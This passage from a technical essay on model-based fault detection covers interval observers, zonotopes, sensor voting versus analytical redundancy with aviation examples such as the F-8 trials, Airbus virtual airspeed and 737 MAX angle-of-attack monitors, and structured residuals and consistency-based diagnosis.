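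If the starting temperature is uncertain by 1, the limit begins at 1.05 and falls to 0.62, then 0.41, and so on towards its steady value of 0.19. *On the Relationship between Interval Observers and Invariant Sets in Fault Detection* also distinguishes thresholds that adapt in real time from sets that describe steady behaviour.

As with the one-step residual, disturbance and noise can partly cancel a fault's effect, so an alarm is certain only if the fault shifts the reading by more than twice the limit, or 0.38. Pourasghar, Puig and Ocampo-Martinez derive the general rule for linear plants in *Interval Observer versus Set-membership Approaches for Fault Detection in Uncertain Systems*. The smallest fault certain to cause an alarm must shift the reading by twice the half-width of the predicted range plus twice the noise bound, which here is 2 × 0.14 + 2 × 0.05.

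| What goes wrong | Shift in the residual | Is an alarm certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Heater delivers 0.1 too much | 0.2 once settled | No |
| Heater delivers 0.2 too much | 0.4 once settled | Yes |
| Coefficient is 0.92, box held at 5 | 0.2 once settled | No |
| Coefficient is 0.92, box held at 10 | 0.4 once settled | Yes |
| Sensor suddenly reads 1 too high | 1 at onset, then falling to 0.2 | Yes, at onset |
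| Sensor drifts slowly to 1 too high | About 0.2 | No |

The observer absorbs 80% of a lasting sensor bias, so by the 0.38 rule a bias introduced slowly may stay hidden until it reaches about 1.9. This figure is somewhat pessimistic because the rule is applied to each reading separately. To lower the residual by the full 0.19, the noise must be +0.05 at all the earlier readings and −0.05 at the present one, which cannot happen twice in a row. Disturbance and noise can lower the residual indefinitely by at most 0.11, so a lasting bias above 1.5 eventually causes an alarm.

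With random noise, detection would usually come much sooner. If the disturbance and noise vary independently and uniformly within their bounds, the healthy residual has a standard deviation of 0.046, and a lasting bias of 1 puts more than half the readings outside the limit. But the bounds also allow a steady draught that cools the box by 0.05 per step, and such a draught would hide that bias completely.

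### Zonotopes

A zonotope can tilt with the true set, which an upright box cannot do. It consists of a centre *c* and a list of vectors called generators, g₁, g₂ and so on. It contains every point c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + …, where each ξ lies between −1 and 1. If G is the matrix with the generators as its columns, one step of the plant gives:

c⁺ = A c + B u

G⁺ = [A G, D]

The columns of D are the generators of the disturbance. This step is exact for a linear plant. In the rotating example, the square's generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.6, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.6), which describe the tilted square with no extra area.

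A measurement confines the state to a strip, the region where C x is within v_max of the reading. The part of a zonotope inside a strip is usually not a zonotope, so the monitor encloses it in a new one:

c′ = c + λ (y − C c)

G′ = [(I − λC) G, λ v_max]

Any vector λ gives a valid enclosure, and the designer picks one that makes the enclosure small. The first equation is an observer correction with gain λ. Pourasghar and colleagues show that intersecting with the strip in this way gives the same set as a zonotopic observer that uses the current reading, if both methods use the gain that minimises the sum of the squared entries of G′. That gain is given by the Kalman filter's formula, with G Gᵀ in place of the covariance.

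The strip is still worth using when the computer can calculate the intersection exactly. In the one-state box, intervals describe the exact set, and intersecting them detects any lasting sensor bias above 1.1, while the observer detects only those above 1.5. For larger plants, constrained zonotopes add linear equations that the ξ values must satisfy, which makes the intersection exact but takes more storage.

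A zonotopic observer adds generators to its set at every time step. In *Comparison of Recent Advances in Set-membership Techniques*, Silvestre (2024) ran a three-state model of an aircraft's pitch for 20 steps without removing any generators. By the end, storing the set took 6 numbers with intervals, 332 with zonotopes and 1,932 with constrained zonotopes.

Programs limit the number of generators through order reduction. A common method keeps the long generators and replaces the short ones with an axis-aligned box that encloses their combined effect. For example, the generators (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) become (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), which doubles the area they cover. This brings back the wrapping effect on a smaller scale. Software such as *ZETA* (2025), a MATLAB library for zonotope-based estimation and fault diagnosis, handles these operations, but the designer still has to trade accuracy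 against computing time.

### Experiments

Mu and colleagues compared five set-based methods with principal component analysis and an extended Kalman filter whose innovations fed a CUSUM-like test. Their best method uses intervals and adds redundant variables. For instance, if two chemicals convert into each other at an uncertain rate, the rate cancels out of the sum of their concentrations, so tight limits on the sum help limit each concentration. The table shows detection delays in simulations of a chemical reactor and a three-tank sewer.

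| Fault | Principal component analysis | Kalman filter | Best set method | Other four set methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor: inlet concentration out of bounds | 0.45 min | 0.57 min | 1.47 min | Missed |
| Reactor: residence time falls by 40% | 0.06 min | 0.15 min | 0.72 min | Missed |
| Sewer: inflow out of bounds | 5 min | – | 30 min | Three took 30 min, one missed |
| Sewer: leak in a tank | 3.5 min | – | 47.5 min | Missed |

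The set methods were slower, but they raised no false alarms while their bounds held, whereas the other two methods raised many. When a rate constant in the reactor stayed at 40, the Kalman filter's test statistic kept growing and gave a clear false alarm. That value was within the allowed range of 10 to 50 but above the filter's assumed mean of 30. Mu and colleagues left the Kalman filter out of the sewer tests because the valve constants there were also fixed but unknown.

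Set methods can miss large parameter errors when the allowed range is wide. In a simulated batch reactor, one rate constant dropped to 8, below its allowed range of 16 to 160. The Kalman filter detected the change immediately, but none of the set methods detected it before the simulation ended. The new value was half the lower limit but fell outside the range by only about 5% of the range's width.

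In the small reactor, the best method took 1.3 milliseconds per step, well within the 0.9 seconds between readings. Larger plants are harder to handle. In *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems*, Holzinger and Althoff (2026) tested 14 observers on the same simulated plants. On a mildly nonlinear oscillator with two states, all 14 worked and took at most 27 milliseconds per step. On a chain of 30 water tanks, only three completed 100 steps. Some of the others needed too much computation, and in the rest the sets grew until they included negative water levels, where the model's square roots are undefined. The three that finished took 195, 326 and 1,256 milliseconds per step, so one was too slow for readings every 500 milliseconds. Holzinger and Althoff measured state estimation, not fault detection, but wider sets also mean that a fault must be larger to guarantee its detection.

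Silvestre tested fault detection on a simulated network of agents that average their values while one of them misbehaves, and the choice of shape greatly affected how soon the fault was detected. Filters using constrained zonotopes detected it at step 5 and those using intervals at step 31, while those using ordinary zonotopes had not detected it by step 40. Filters using a newer shape, which can also represent round noise bounds exactly, detected it at step 4. Running the filters for all the candidate faults took about a second per step with constrained zonotopes and 1.7 seconds with the newer shape. Silvestre did not expect either to work in real time.

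Observers without set-based guarantees also miss faults. *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* reports a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% and three missed faults out of nine in a simulated wind farm. One of the missed faults stayed within the estimated variability of the residual. Active diagnosis, which applies test inputs to the system, can sometimes reveal such faults, though Sheikhi and colleagues call it underexplored.

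### Who supplies the bounds

In a simulation, the researcher knows the bounds on the disturbance. *Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) tests observers that must learn the plant's dynamics, but gives them accurate bounds of ±0.2 on the disturbance, which is the sum of two sine waves with amplitudes of 0.15 and 0.05.

On a real plant, engineers have to get the bounds from sensor specifications, physical limits or recordings. Puig describes two ways to estimate parameter ranges from fault-free data. One finds a range wide enough for the model's predictions to cover every reading. The other keeps only the parameter values that are each consistent with all the readings. Neither can account for conditions that did not occur during the recording.

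Mu and colleagues tested bounds that were nearly right by giving the reactor's disturbances and noise Gaussian distributions and setting each bound at three standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of values. Over 12 minutes, with 800 steps and six uncertain quantities, about 13 values would fall outside their bounds on average. The best set method raised false alarms in 12% of healthy runs. The other methods' enclosures were so loose that they hid the violations, as they had hidden the faults.

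A false alarm also leaves the monitor without a valid set to continue from. In the heated box, the next reading supplies a new set, and for observable linear plants, a few later readings are enough to build one. Mu and colleagues knew of no general method for nonlinear plants with unmeasured states, and concluded that set-based detection was unusable in its current form if the bounds were uncertain.

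An alarm therefore proves only that the model or at least one of the bounds is wrong. *Adaptive Set Observers Design for Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems* (2010) similarly notes, for its own parameter estimates, that if the state leaves the computed limits, either the theorems' conditions do not hold or the noise and disturbance are very large. An alarm is still enough reason to stop relying on a controller's safety guarantee if the proof of that guarantee uses the same model and bounds.

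Engineers still need independent reasons to trust the bounds before they can blame the dynamics for an alarm, and they lose those reasons if they widen the bounds after every unexplained alarm. Suppose the box is held at 10, its true coefficient is 0.92, and the engineers respond to alarms by raising the disturbance bound from 0.05 to 0.25. The limit on the residual then rises from 0.19 to 0.59. The wrong coefficient shifts the residual by 0.4, and the real disturbance and noise add at most 0.19. The total never exceeds 0.59, so the monitor never raises another alarm at that temperature.

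## Computed redundancy compared with duplicate sensors

A designer who does not trust the model or its bounds can install more sensors. In this approach, called hardware redundancy, several sensors measure the same quantity and a computer compares their readings. Analytical redundancy replaces one of those readings with a value that a model computes from other measurements.

When two identical sensors disagree, the computer can tell that something is wrong but not which sensor is faulty. With three, it can outvote the one that disagrees or use the middle reading. After one failure only two sensors remain, so the computer can detect a second failure but not isolate it. Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978) point out in *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification* that the third sensor is essentially there to vote. It adds little while all the sensors work, but it still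 costs money to buy and maintain.

### Faults with a common cause

Voting works well only if sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors fail on about 3 flights in 100 million. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables a second sensor, the figure rises to about 3 flights in a million. If the two failed sensors agree, they outvote the good one.

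Two sensors failed in this way on XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320 that crashed off the French coast on 27 November 2008 during a check flight at the end of a lease. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, each with a vane that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle is too large. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, probably without masking the sensors properly, and water had entered at least two of them. According to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at about 32,000 feet and stayed fixed for the rest of the flight. They were stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of BEA's final report.

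The two frozen sensors read 3.7 and 4.2 degrees, close to each other and normal for cruise. Later, the crew slowed the aircraft at about 4,000 feet to check that its automatic stall protections would engage, although the Airbus manual required the check to take place no lower than about 10,000 feet. The frozen sensors kept the protections from engaging. The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning at 99 knots, but the crew lost control and all seven people on board died. The investigators also criticised the crew's lack of training for such flights. A simple vote among the sensors would not have exposed the fault, since the middle value would have stayed at 4.2 degrees as the third reading rose.

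The same kind of fault can also trigger a protection needlessly. In November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321 during its climb. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the two sensors were reporting 4.5 degrees when the crew disengaged the autopilot. The limit at that speed was 4.2 degrees, so the protection engaged and lowered the nose. The third sensor was correct, but the flight computer rejected its reading because it differed from the other two.

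On flight 888T, a monitor that checked the angle-of-attack sensors against the lift equation could have rejected the two frozen ones, even though they agreed. During the check, the aircraft slowed from 167 to 99 knots with the same flap setting. Lift is proportional to the square of speed, so the wing's lift coefficient had to nearly triple to keep supporting the aircraft's weight. That requires a much larger angle of attack, but the two sensors showed no change.

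### Physical relations as the third vote

In June 1975, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory began a study for NASA of whether relations like this could replace the third sensor. The test aircraft was the F-8 Digital Fly-by-Wire, a converted fighter whose computers turned the pilot's commands into electrical signals. *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis* (Deckert, 1983) describes the algorithm flown on the aircraft. It monitored ten pairs of instruments, including accelerometers, gyros, altimeters, Mach meters and angle-of-attack vanes.

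Duplicate sensors did the detecting. For each type of sensor, the engineers chose a bias B that would count as a failure. Every 0.06 seconds, the computer averaged the difference between the two sensors over a short window, and it raised an alarm if the average exceeded three-quarters of B. With this threshold, a bias of B/2 is as likely to cause an alarm as a bias of B is to escape one. If σ is the standard deviation of one sensor's noise, keeping both probabilities at 1 in 10,000 takes a window of about

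N = 426 (σ/B)²

readings. For angle of attack, B was 2 degrees and the window was nine readings, or about half a second.

Physical relations then isolated the faulty sensor. The computer formed a residual for each of the two suspects by comparing it with a value calculated from other types of sensor. It used four kinds of relation:

- **Rotational kinematics.** Turning rates from the gyros, added up over time, should match the change in measured attitude.
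- **Translational kinematics.** Measured acceleration, added up over time, should match the change in the aircraft's velocity through the air.
- **Altitude kinematics.** Vertical acceleration, added up twice, should match the change in measured altitude.
- **Translational dynamics.** Measured acceleration should match the value that a stored aerodynamic model predicts from the speed, the angle of attack and the positions of the control surfaces.

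The kinematic relations follow from the laws of motion and hold for any aircraft. Only the translational dynamics relation contains the F-8's aerodynamic coefficients, so an error in them can affect only that relation. The algorithm used this relation to isolate faults in the angle-of-attack vanes and the lateral accelerometers.

### Subtracting the worst-case error

Each residual went into a modified version of Wald's sequential test. With the residual *r* and the fault size *m* in units of the noise, each reading adds

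s = m (r − E − m/2)

to the sum for that sensor. (Deckert uses the opposite sign.) The new term E is the largest error that a healthy sensor and an imperfect model could produce at that moment. The computer recalculated it at every step from a list of error sources, such as misaligned gyros, wrong scale factors, wrong aerodynamic coefficients and wind shear. It declared a sensor conditionally failed when the sum became positive, and unconditionally failed when the sum reached 9.2, which is the natural logarithm of 10,000.

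Suppose *m* is 2 and E is 0.5. A faulty sensor's total then rises by an average of 1 per reading, so isolation takes about nine readings, compared with about five if E were zero. If the model adds a constant error of 0.5 to a healthy sensor's residual, that sensor's total falls by an average of 2 per reading, the same as in the standard test with a perfect model. As long as E is at least as large as the model error, that error cannot make a wrong identification more likely than the designer intended.

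If E is half the fault size or more, the sum does not grow and the test cannot isolate the fault. With interval observers, the smallest fault certain to cause an alarm was also twice the largest healthy error. Deckert writes that choosing E took considerable engineering judgement, because a low value makes the test unreliable and a high one makes it slow.

The algorithm identified a sensor as faulty only on evidence against that sensor, never just because the other sensor in the pair seemed to be working. If the two sensors came back into agreement, it cancelled the alarm and started again. For most sensors, it also stopped trying to identify the fault after a time limit, which was 15 seconds for angle of attack.

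### What happened in flight

The first version flew seven times between September 1979 and February 1980, and a revised version flew six times between October 1980 and July 1981, for a total of about nine hours of flight time. The algorithm ran alongside the aircraft's existing fault monitor and did not affect the controls. The pilot could use software to add simulated faults to the sensor signals.

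The next table gives average isolation times for the revised version, measured from the moment the fault appeared. The aircraft was flying steadily at Mach 0.6 and an altitude of 6,100 metres, and each fault was 1.5 times B.

| Sensor | Bias added | Relation used | Seconds to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral accelerometer | 0.3 g | Mainly translational dynamics | 0.30 |
| Angle-of-attack vane | 3 degrees | Translational dynamics | 0.54 |
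| Pitch rate gyro | 3 degrees per second | Rotational kinematics | 0.90 |
| Normal accelerometer | 0.3 g | Mainly translational kinematics | 6.51 |
| Longitudinal accelerometer | 0.3 g | Translational kinematics | 7.26 |

The last two took longest because of the wind. When the wind changes speed, the aircraft's velocity through the air changes without a matching acceleration, which looks like an accelerometer fault. E therefore had to allow for a strong wind shear, and the accumulated effect of the fault had to exceed that allowance. Deckert suggests reducing the allowance in calm air. The relation that depends on the aerodynamic model gave the fastest times in the table, so avoiding that model slows detection.

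The first version also encountered two real failures. A break in the circuit of one angle-of-attack vane caused false readings at Mach 1.05, and the algorithm identified the faulty vane 24 seconds before the existing monitor detected any fault. On another flight, a computer that read the first sensor of every pair failed, and all those signals jumped to their extreme values. The algorithm rejected all of them within 1.3 seconds. This was a common-cause fault, but it affected only one signal in each pair, so the two signals still differed.

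The engineers also tested the algorithm with a deliberately wrong model. In a 3.4 g turn, they set the model's lift coefficient 10% too low and added a 3-degree bias to one vane. The wrong coefficient shifted the healthy vane's residual in the same direction as the fault, but it stayed below E. The algorithm identified the faulty vane after about 0.6 seconds. In some other conditions, mostly at high angles of attack, it could not determine which vane was faulty, but it never identified the healthy one as faulty.

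This is good evidence that sensor isolation can work despite an error in the dynamics, but not that the algorithm could have found the error. Isolation started only when two sensors of the same type disagreed, so nothing tested the lift coefficient while the vanes agreed. A disagreement also ended within seconds or at a time limit, so the relations had to be accurate only briefly. A controller's safety proof, by contrast, requires its model to be right for as long as the controller runs.

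### A bias shared by both Mach meters

In the last three flights, the revised algorithm isolated the simulated faults very well, except for a positive bias in a normal accelerometer during tight turns, which it struggled to isolate. After a long analysis, the engineers concluded that both Mach meters were reading 0.05 too low. Both drew air from the same pressure openings, so they had the same error and comparing their readings did not reveal it. When the engineers removed the error from the recorded data and reran the algorithm, it isolated the accelerometer faults correctly.

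The problem appeared only in turns because the normal-accelerometer relation multiplies the speed by the pitch rate, which is close to zero in steady, straight flight. A Mach error of 0.05 is about 16 metres per second. At a pitch rate of 0.09 radians per second, which Deckert gives for one of the turns, this error creates a false acceleration of about 0.15 g, half the size of the fault the pilot was inserting.

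Deckert and colleagues had anticipated faults like this in a 1978 design, which ran the isolation tests periodically, even when the sensors agreed, to find changes that affected both sensors of a pair. But the Mach meter test in the version that flew responded only to changes in bias, so even a periodic run might well have missed a constant bias. The engineers found the error by analysing recordings on the ground, starting from a symptom in a different sensor.

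### The slow part of the residual

Deckert's main conclusion was that interpreting slow components in the residual mattered much more than choosing an optimal decision rule. A steady offset might come from a failed sensor or from an ordinary error in a sensor or the model, and the design depended on telling failures from ordinary errors.

The history of the project supports this. Between the two versions, the sequential test stayed the same, and most of the work went into error terms and sensor behaviour. The altimeters, for example, lagged by half a second and stuck, with hysteresis of 10 to 30 metres. The designers had expected altitude to give the strongest test for normal accelerometers at small bank angles. After they allowed for the sticking, the altitude test was weaker than the alternatives, and Deckert suggested dropping it.

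He also warned that this much analysis would be impractical for a fleet if every aircraft or replacement sensor needed it again. He acknowledged that nine hours was too short to measure error rates. Even with no false alarms in nine hours, the true rate could be as high as one every three hours, at 95% confidence.

### Computed airspeed on Airbus aircraft

Airbus supplements its three physical sensors with computed values, called virtual sensors. Goupil, Dayre and Brot, engineers at Airbus, describe one such scheme in *From theory to flight tests* (2014). In an example using flight data, two of the three airspeed readings diverge from the true speed together, so the usual vote would select a wrong speed. Two virtual sensors, which estimate the airspeed independently, stay close to the third reading, which is correct.

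The method weights each physical reading by its distance from a virtual sensor. The weight is 1 below a distance T₁, 0 above T₂, and falls linearly between them. When two sensors fail, the selected speed is briefly disturbed and then returns to the reading of the one good sensor. When the faults disappear, the method readmits the two sensors automatically. The method assumes that the virtual sensors do not fail in the same way as the physical ones.

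Goupil and colleagues also state that the chance of a fault occurring and going undetected must be below one in a billion per flight hour. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the monitor may miss only one in 10,000 occurrences. False alarms must be rarer than failures of the flight control computer.

A computed airspeed is now in airline service. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes the Digital Back-Up Speed, which a computer derives mainly from angle of attack, weight and load factor. The load factor *n* is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight W, so in its simplest form the relation is:

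n W = ½ ρ V² S C_L(α)

Here ρ is air density, S is wing area, and C_L is the lift coefficient at angle of attack α. Solving for V gives the airspeed, which Airbus states is accurate to within 15 knots. If two of the three air data sources fail, the computer checks the remaining one against this value, so the autopilot can stay engaged. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) adds that the engines can be another source of airspeed.

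By early 2026, 31% of A320-family aircraft and 11% of A330s had the function, according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026). It activates more than once a day across the fleet, but this rate does not distinguish justified activations from unnecessary ones.

Unlike a vote among airspeed sensors, this calculation depends on the aerodynamic model. But a lift coefficient 10% too high would lower the computed speed by only about 5%, or 12 knots at 250 knots. That is within the stated accuracy, so comparing the computed speed with measured airspeed would probably not reveal the error in the coefficient.

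The calculation also depends on the angle-of-attack sensors, so it can share their faults. The US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* addressed this problem in the back-up speed scale, an older Airbus display that relied on angle of attack. The scale could be wrong if ice affected two sensors at once, so the directive required new emergency guidance for pilots.

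### Boeing's angle-of-attack monitors

The Boeing 737 MAX has only two angle-of-attack vanes. In each of the fatal accidents of 2018 and 2019, one vane sent false readings to the flight control system. During the review that followed, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked Boeing to consider adding a third. FlightGlobal reports that Boeing studied this and decided against it. EASA accepted that adding a third sensor to the 737's old system architecture would take significant engineering effort, and that there was no formal requirement for one. Boeing's alternative was a set of monitors and a manual switch for choosing the air data source, which EASA judged more robust than the existing design.

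Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes the enhanced system's five monitors. One checks that the vanes briefly swing to a high value at liftoff, and another checks that they settle near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. A third checks for signs of a bird strike, in which a vane can jump to a very high value and lose its heating current. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see an "AOA FAIL" alert for the left or right side. If the monitors miss a fault, the pilots can use a separate switch to silence the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall.

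Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 MAX and the previous generation of 737s for angle-of-attack failures. They report that the new monitors would have caught every one. The records cover far more flying than the F-8 programme's nine hours, and the failures were real. Boeing does not give the number of failures, so readers cannot tell how precisely the search measures the chance of a miss. Boeing may also have used some of these failures to design the monitors, which would make this a weaker test.

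Boeing has not published a false-alarm rate with these results. The same records could supply one, since nearly all of them must come from flights with healthy vanes. An unnecessary alert would be less dangerous than the false readings in the two accidents, but it would still remove good data from a system with only two sensors.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737-10, the first model with the new system, on 20 October 2026 (Boeing, 2026). The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out two deadlines triggered by that certification. From 20 October 2027, a new 737 MAX cannot receive its first US airworthiness certificate without the safety enhancements or an equivalent. From 20 October 2029, the same requirement applies to aircraft already in US service. The manufacturer must pay by law, according to the FAA's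 *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*.

These monitors are much simpler than an observer. In *Analytical Sensor Redundancy Assessment*, Mulcare, Downing and Smith (1988) designed an observer at Lockheed to determine which of two sensors to trust when they disagree. The observer has to run a model of the aircraft's motion throughout the flight, and they suspected that keeping the model consistent with the aircraft would be the biggest practical problem. They tested the design only in simulations that ran slower or faster than real time, because the real-time test facility closed.

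Boeing's three published checks need only a rough expectation of how a vane should behave at a particular moment. They compare each vane with that expectation instead of with the other vane, so they may still detect a failure when both vanes fail together. But none of the three would obviously catch a vane that froze at a normal angle in cruise, as two did on flight 888T.

The checks would reveal little about a wrong dynamics model either. If the aircraft's lift coefficient were 10% below the value in a controller's model, the vanes would still swing up at take-off and settle afterwards, so the aircraft would pass both checks.

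## Isolating the fault with structured residuals

On the F-8, a disagreement between duplicate sensors revealed a fault, and physical relations then showed which sensor was wrong. Structured residuals, which Janos Gertler developed in the 1980s, combine these two steps. The designer builds several residuals, each unaffected by some of the possible faults, so that the set of residuals crossing their thresholds indicates which fault occurred. This method uses only whether each residual crosses its threshold, whereas a Beard–Jones filter relies on the residual keeping a fixed direction.

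### Signatures for the heated box

With a second thermometer in the heated box, the monitor can compute three residuals:

r₁₂ = y₁ − y₂

r₁ = y₁⁺ − 0.9 y₁ − u

r₂ = y₂⁺ − 0.9 y₂ − u

The residual r₁₂ compares the sensors with each other, while r₁ and r₂ each compare one sensor with the model. The table shows the residuals' settled values with the box held at 10. The last column gives each fault's three-digit signature, with a 1 for each residual the fault affects and a 0 for each it doesn't.

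| What is wrong | r₁₂ | r₁ | r₂ | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 reads 2 too high | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 110 |
| Sensor 2 reads 2 too high | −2 | 0 | 0.2 | 101 |
| Heater delivers 0.2 too much | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 011 |
| Coefficient is 0.92, not 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 011 |

The second thermometer makes it possible to tell a sensor fault from the others, even if the fault developed too slowly to cause a jump. It does not help distinguish a heater fault from a coefficient fault, because both change the real temperature, which both thermometers measure correctly.

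Lowering the temperature from 10 to 5 separates these two causes. The coefficient's effect is 0.02x, so it halves from 0.2 to 0.1, while the heater's effect stays at 0.2. The signature is 011 in both cases, so the engineer has to compare the sizes of the residuals.

This test works for a constant heater bias but not for every heater fault. Suppose the heater delivers 25% more heat than commanded. Holding the box at 10 takes a command of 0.8, and the residual is 0.2. At 5, the command is 0.4 and the residual is 0.1, the same as with the wrong coefficient. To tell the two faults apart, the engineer needs data in which the command and the temperature do not rise and fall together. While the box is warming up, for example, it might be at 5 with a command of 1. The heater fault would produce a residual of 0.25, while the wrong coefficient would produce 0.1.

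### Which assumptions each residual tests

For a plant with dozens of equations, engineers need a systematic way to find the residuals and their signatures. Structural analysis finds them using only a list of the variables in each equation. In the next table, *q* is the heat that actually enters the box. The commands and sensor readings are known, so the last column lists only the unknowns.

| Equation | What it assumes | Unknowns |
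|---|---|---|
| q = u | The heater delivers the commanded heat | q |
| x⁺ = 0.9x + q | The coefficient is right and there is no draught | x, x⁺, q |
| x⁺ is the next value of x | Nothing, since this is a definition | x, x⁺ |
| y₁ = x | Sensor 1 is accurate | x |
| y₂ = x | Sensor 2 is accurate | x |

Engineers draw this list as a bipartite graph, with equations on one side, variables on the other, and a line from each variable to every equation it appears in. The graph needs no parameter values, so it is useful early in a design (*Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, 2019).

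An algorithm called the Dulmage–Mendelsohn decomposition then finds the part of the model that can be checked against measurements. It pairs each unknown with an equation that could be used to calculate it. Any equation left over checks the equations it connects to through these pairs, and together they form the overdetermined part. The box has five equations and three unknowns, so two equations are left over, and all five belong to the overdetermined part.

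Within that part, the engineer looks for minimal overdetermined sets. Each has one more equation than unknowns and contains no smaller set that could be checked separately. The box has three:

- The two sensor equations give r₁₂.
- The heater, the heat balance, the definition and sensor 1 give r₁.
- The heater, the heat balance, the definition and sensor 2 give r₂.

A residual's alarm calls into question the assumptions behind its set of equations. Listing these assumptions for all three residuals reproduces the signature table without simulation.

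The same graph shows which faults the monitor could ever tell apart. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (Jung, 2020) describes a test that removes the equation one fault would violate and checks whether the other fault's equation is still in the overdetermined part. Without the heater equation, only the heat balance determines *q*, so the heat balance can no longer be checked. No residual can therefore respond to a wrong coefficient while being unaffected by every possible heater fault. Engineers record the results in an isolability matrix, with a row and a column for each fault and a mark wherever the structure cannot separate two of them. Apart from the diagonal, the box's matrix has marks only for the heater fault paired with the wrong coefficient.

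Engineers can also use the test to decide where to put a new sensor. Here, a meter that measures the heat entering the box would solve the problem. Comparing its reading with the command tests the heater, and using that reading in place of *u* in the heat balance tests the coefficient without assuming that the heater works. A draught would still look like a wrong coefficient, unless the meter also measured the heat that the draught removes. A third thermometer would not help, because *q* would still be undetermined without the heater equation.

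### What structure cannot promise

Structural analysis gives only an upper bound on which faults can be detected, because a variable may appear in an equation but have too little effect to detect, or its effect may cancel out. In Farges's five-sensor example, a fault in the fourth sensor was undetectable because of how the sensors weight the states. The graph does not include those weights, so structural analysis would wrongly classify the fault as detectable.

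A fault may also be detectable only under some conditions. Nyberg and Frisk give the example of air flowing past an engine's throttle into the intake manifold. When the manifold pressure is below about 53 kilopascals, the flow no longer depends on it, so a residual based on the flow equation cannot detect a fault in the pressure sensor if the faulty reading is also below 53 kilopascals. The structural model does not show this limitation, because the pressure appears in the equation at all times.

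These problems make the signatures overstate what a residual detects. A variable missing from the model has the opposite effect, because a residual may then respond to a fault that should not affect it. Suppose a fault in the electronics of sensor 2 warms the box slightly. Sensor 1 measures the extra heat correctly, but r₁ now responds to the fault in sensor 2, and that fault's signature changes from 101 to 111. The graph analysis is valid only if the list of variables in each equation is complete, and that list is part of the dynamics model.

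### When a residual misses a fault

Suppose each thermometer in the box is off by at most 0.1 and all three thresholds are 0.2. A lasting bias in sensor 1 is certain to trigger r₁₂ if it exceeds 0.4. Once r₁ settles, it reflects only a tenth of the bias, so the bias must exceed 3.9 to be certain to trigger r₁. Between 0.4 and 3.9, the pattern may be 100 instead of 110. The monitor then detects the fault but cannot identify which sensor has it.

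The pattern 100 is not the signature of any other fault. Gertler called a table strongly isolating if missed alarms can never turn one fault's signature into another's. Each signature in the box contains exactly two 1s, so they all have this property except for the two faults that share 011.

Larger tables of fault signatures often fail to separate every fault reliably. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) lists the signatures of 11 faults in a turbocharged petrol engine. With the original seven residuals, one throttle fault is undetectable and three pairs of faults have identical signatures. Four additional residuals make the throttle fault detectable and separate two of the pairs. But the throttle fault disturbs only one of the 11 residuals, and a fault in the intercooler pressure sensor disturbs the same residual plus a second one. If the second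 residual doesn't respond to the sensor fault, the monitor misidentifies it as the throttle fault.

To fix this, Nyberg and Frisk replace most of the 1s in the table with Xs, meaning that the residual may or may not respond. They keep the 0s and set the thresholds high enough that a residual almost never responds to a fault marked 0. In the box, the pattern 100 then means "sensor 1 or sensor 2", which is correct but less specific. In their example, with three tests and three faults, a table of 0s and 1s gives "no fault" when no test responds, while a table with Xs in the right places gives "no fault, fault 1 or fault 2".

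### Several faults at once

A signature table can include combinations of faults, but it grows quickly. Nyberg and Frisk calculate that 20 components with two possible faults each have about 3.5 billion combinations, or 801 if at most two components are faulty.

Researchers in artificial intelligence developed another method, consistency-based diagnosis, which Raymond Reiter formalized in logic in 1987. It uses only the residuals that have raised an alarm. Each alarm produces a conflict, a set of assumptions that cannot all be true. A diagnosis is any set of false assumptions that includes at least one from every conflict, and the goal is to find the smallest such sets.

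Suppose r₁ and r₂ respond in the box but r₁₂ does not. The two conflicts are {sensor 1, heater, heat balance} and {sensor 2, heater, heat balance}. A fault in either the heater or the heat balance alone would explain both conflicts, and so would faults in both sensors. If both thermometers read 2 too high, they agree with each other, and r₁ and r₂ settle at 0.2. Matching the pattern 011 to the signature table would miss this shared error, the kind that affected the F-8's Mach meters.

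In *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*, Cordier, Dague and colleagues trace this difference to what they call the exoneration assumption. Column matching treats a residual below its threshold as proof that everything it tests is working. This requires that each fault always disturbs every residual it could affect, and that two faults never cancel. When both methods make this assumption, they give the same diagnoses. Their example is a circuit of three multipliers and two adders, in which one output is 10 instead of 12 and the other is correct. Column matching diagnoses a fault in one adder, one multiplier, or both. Consistency-based diagnosis also finds two pairs of components whose errors could cancel at the correct output.

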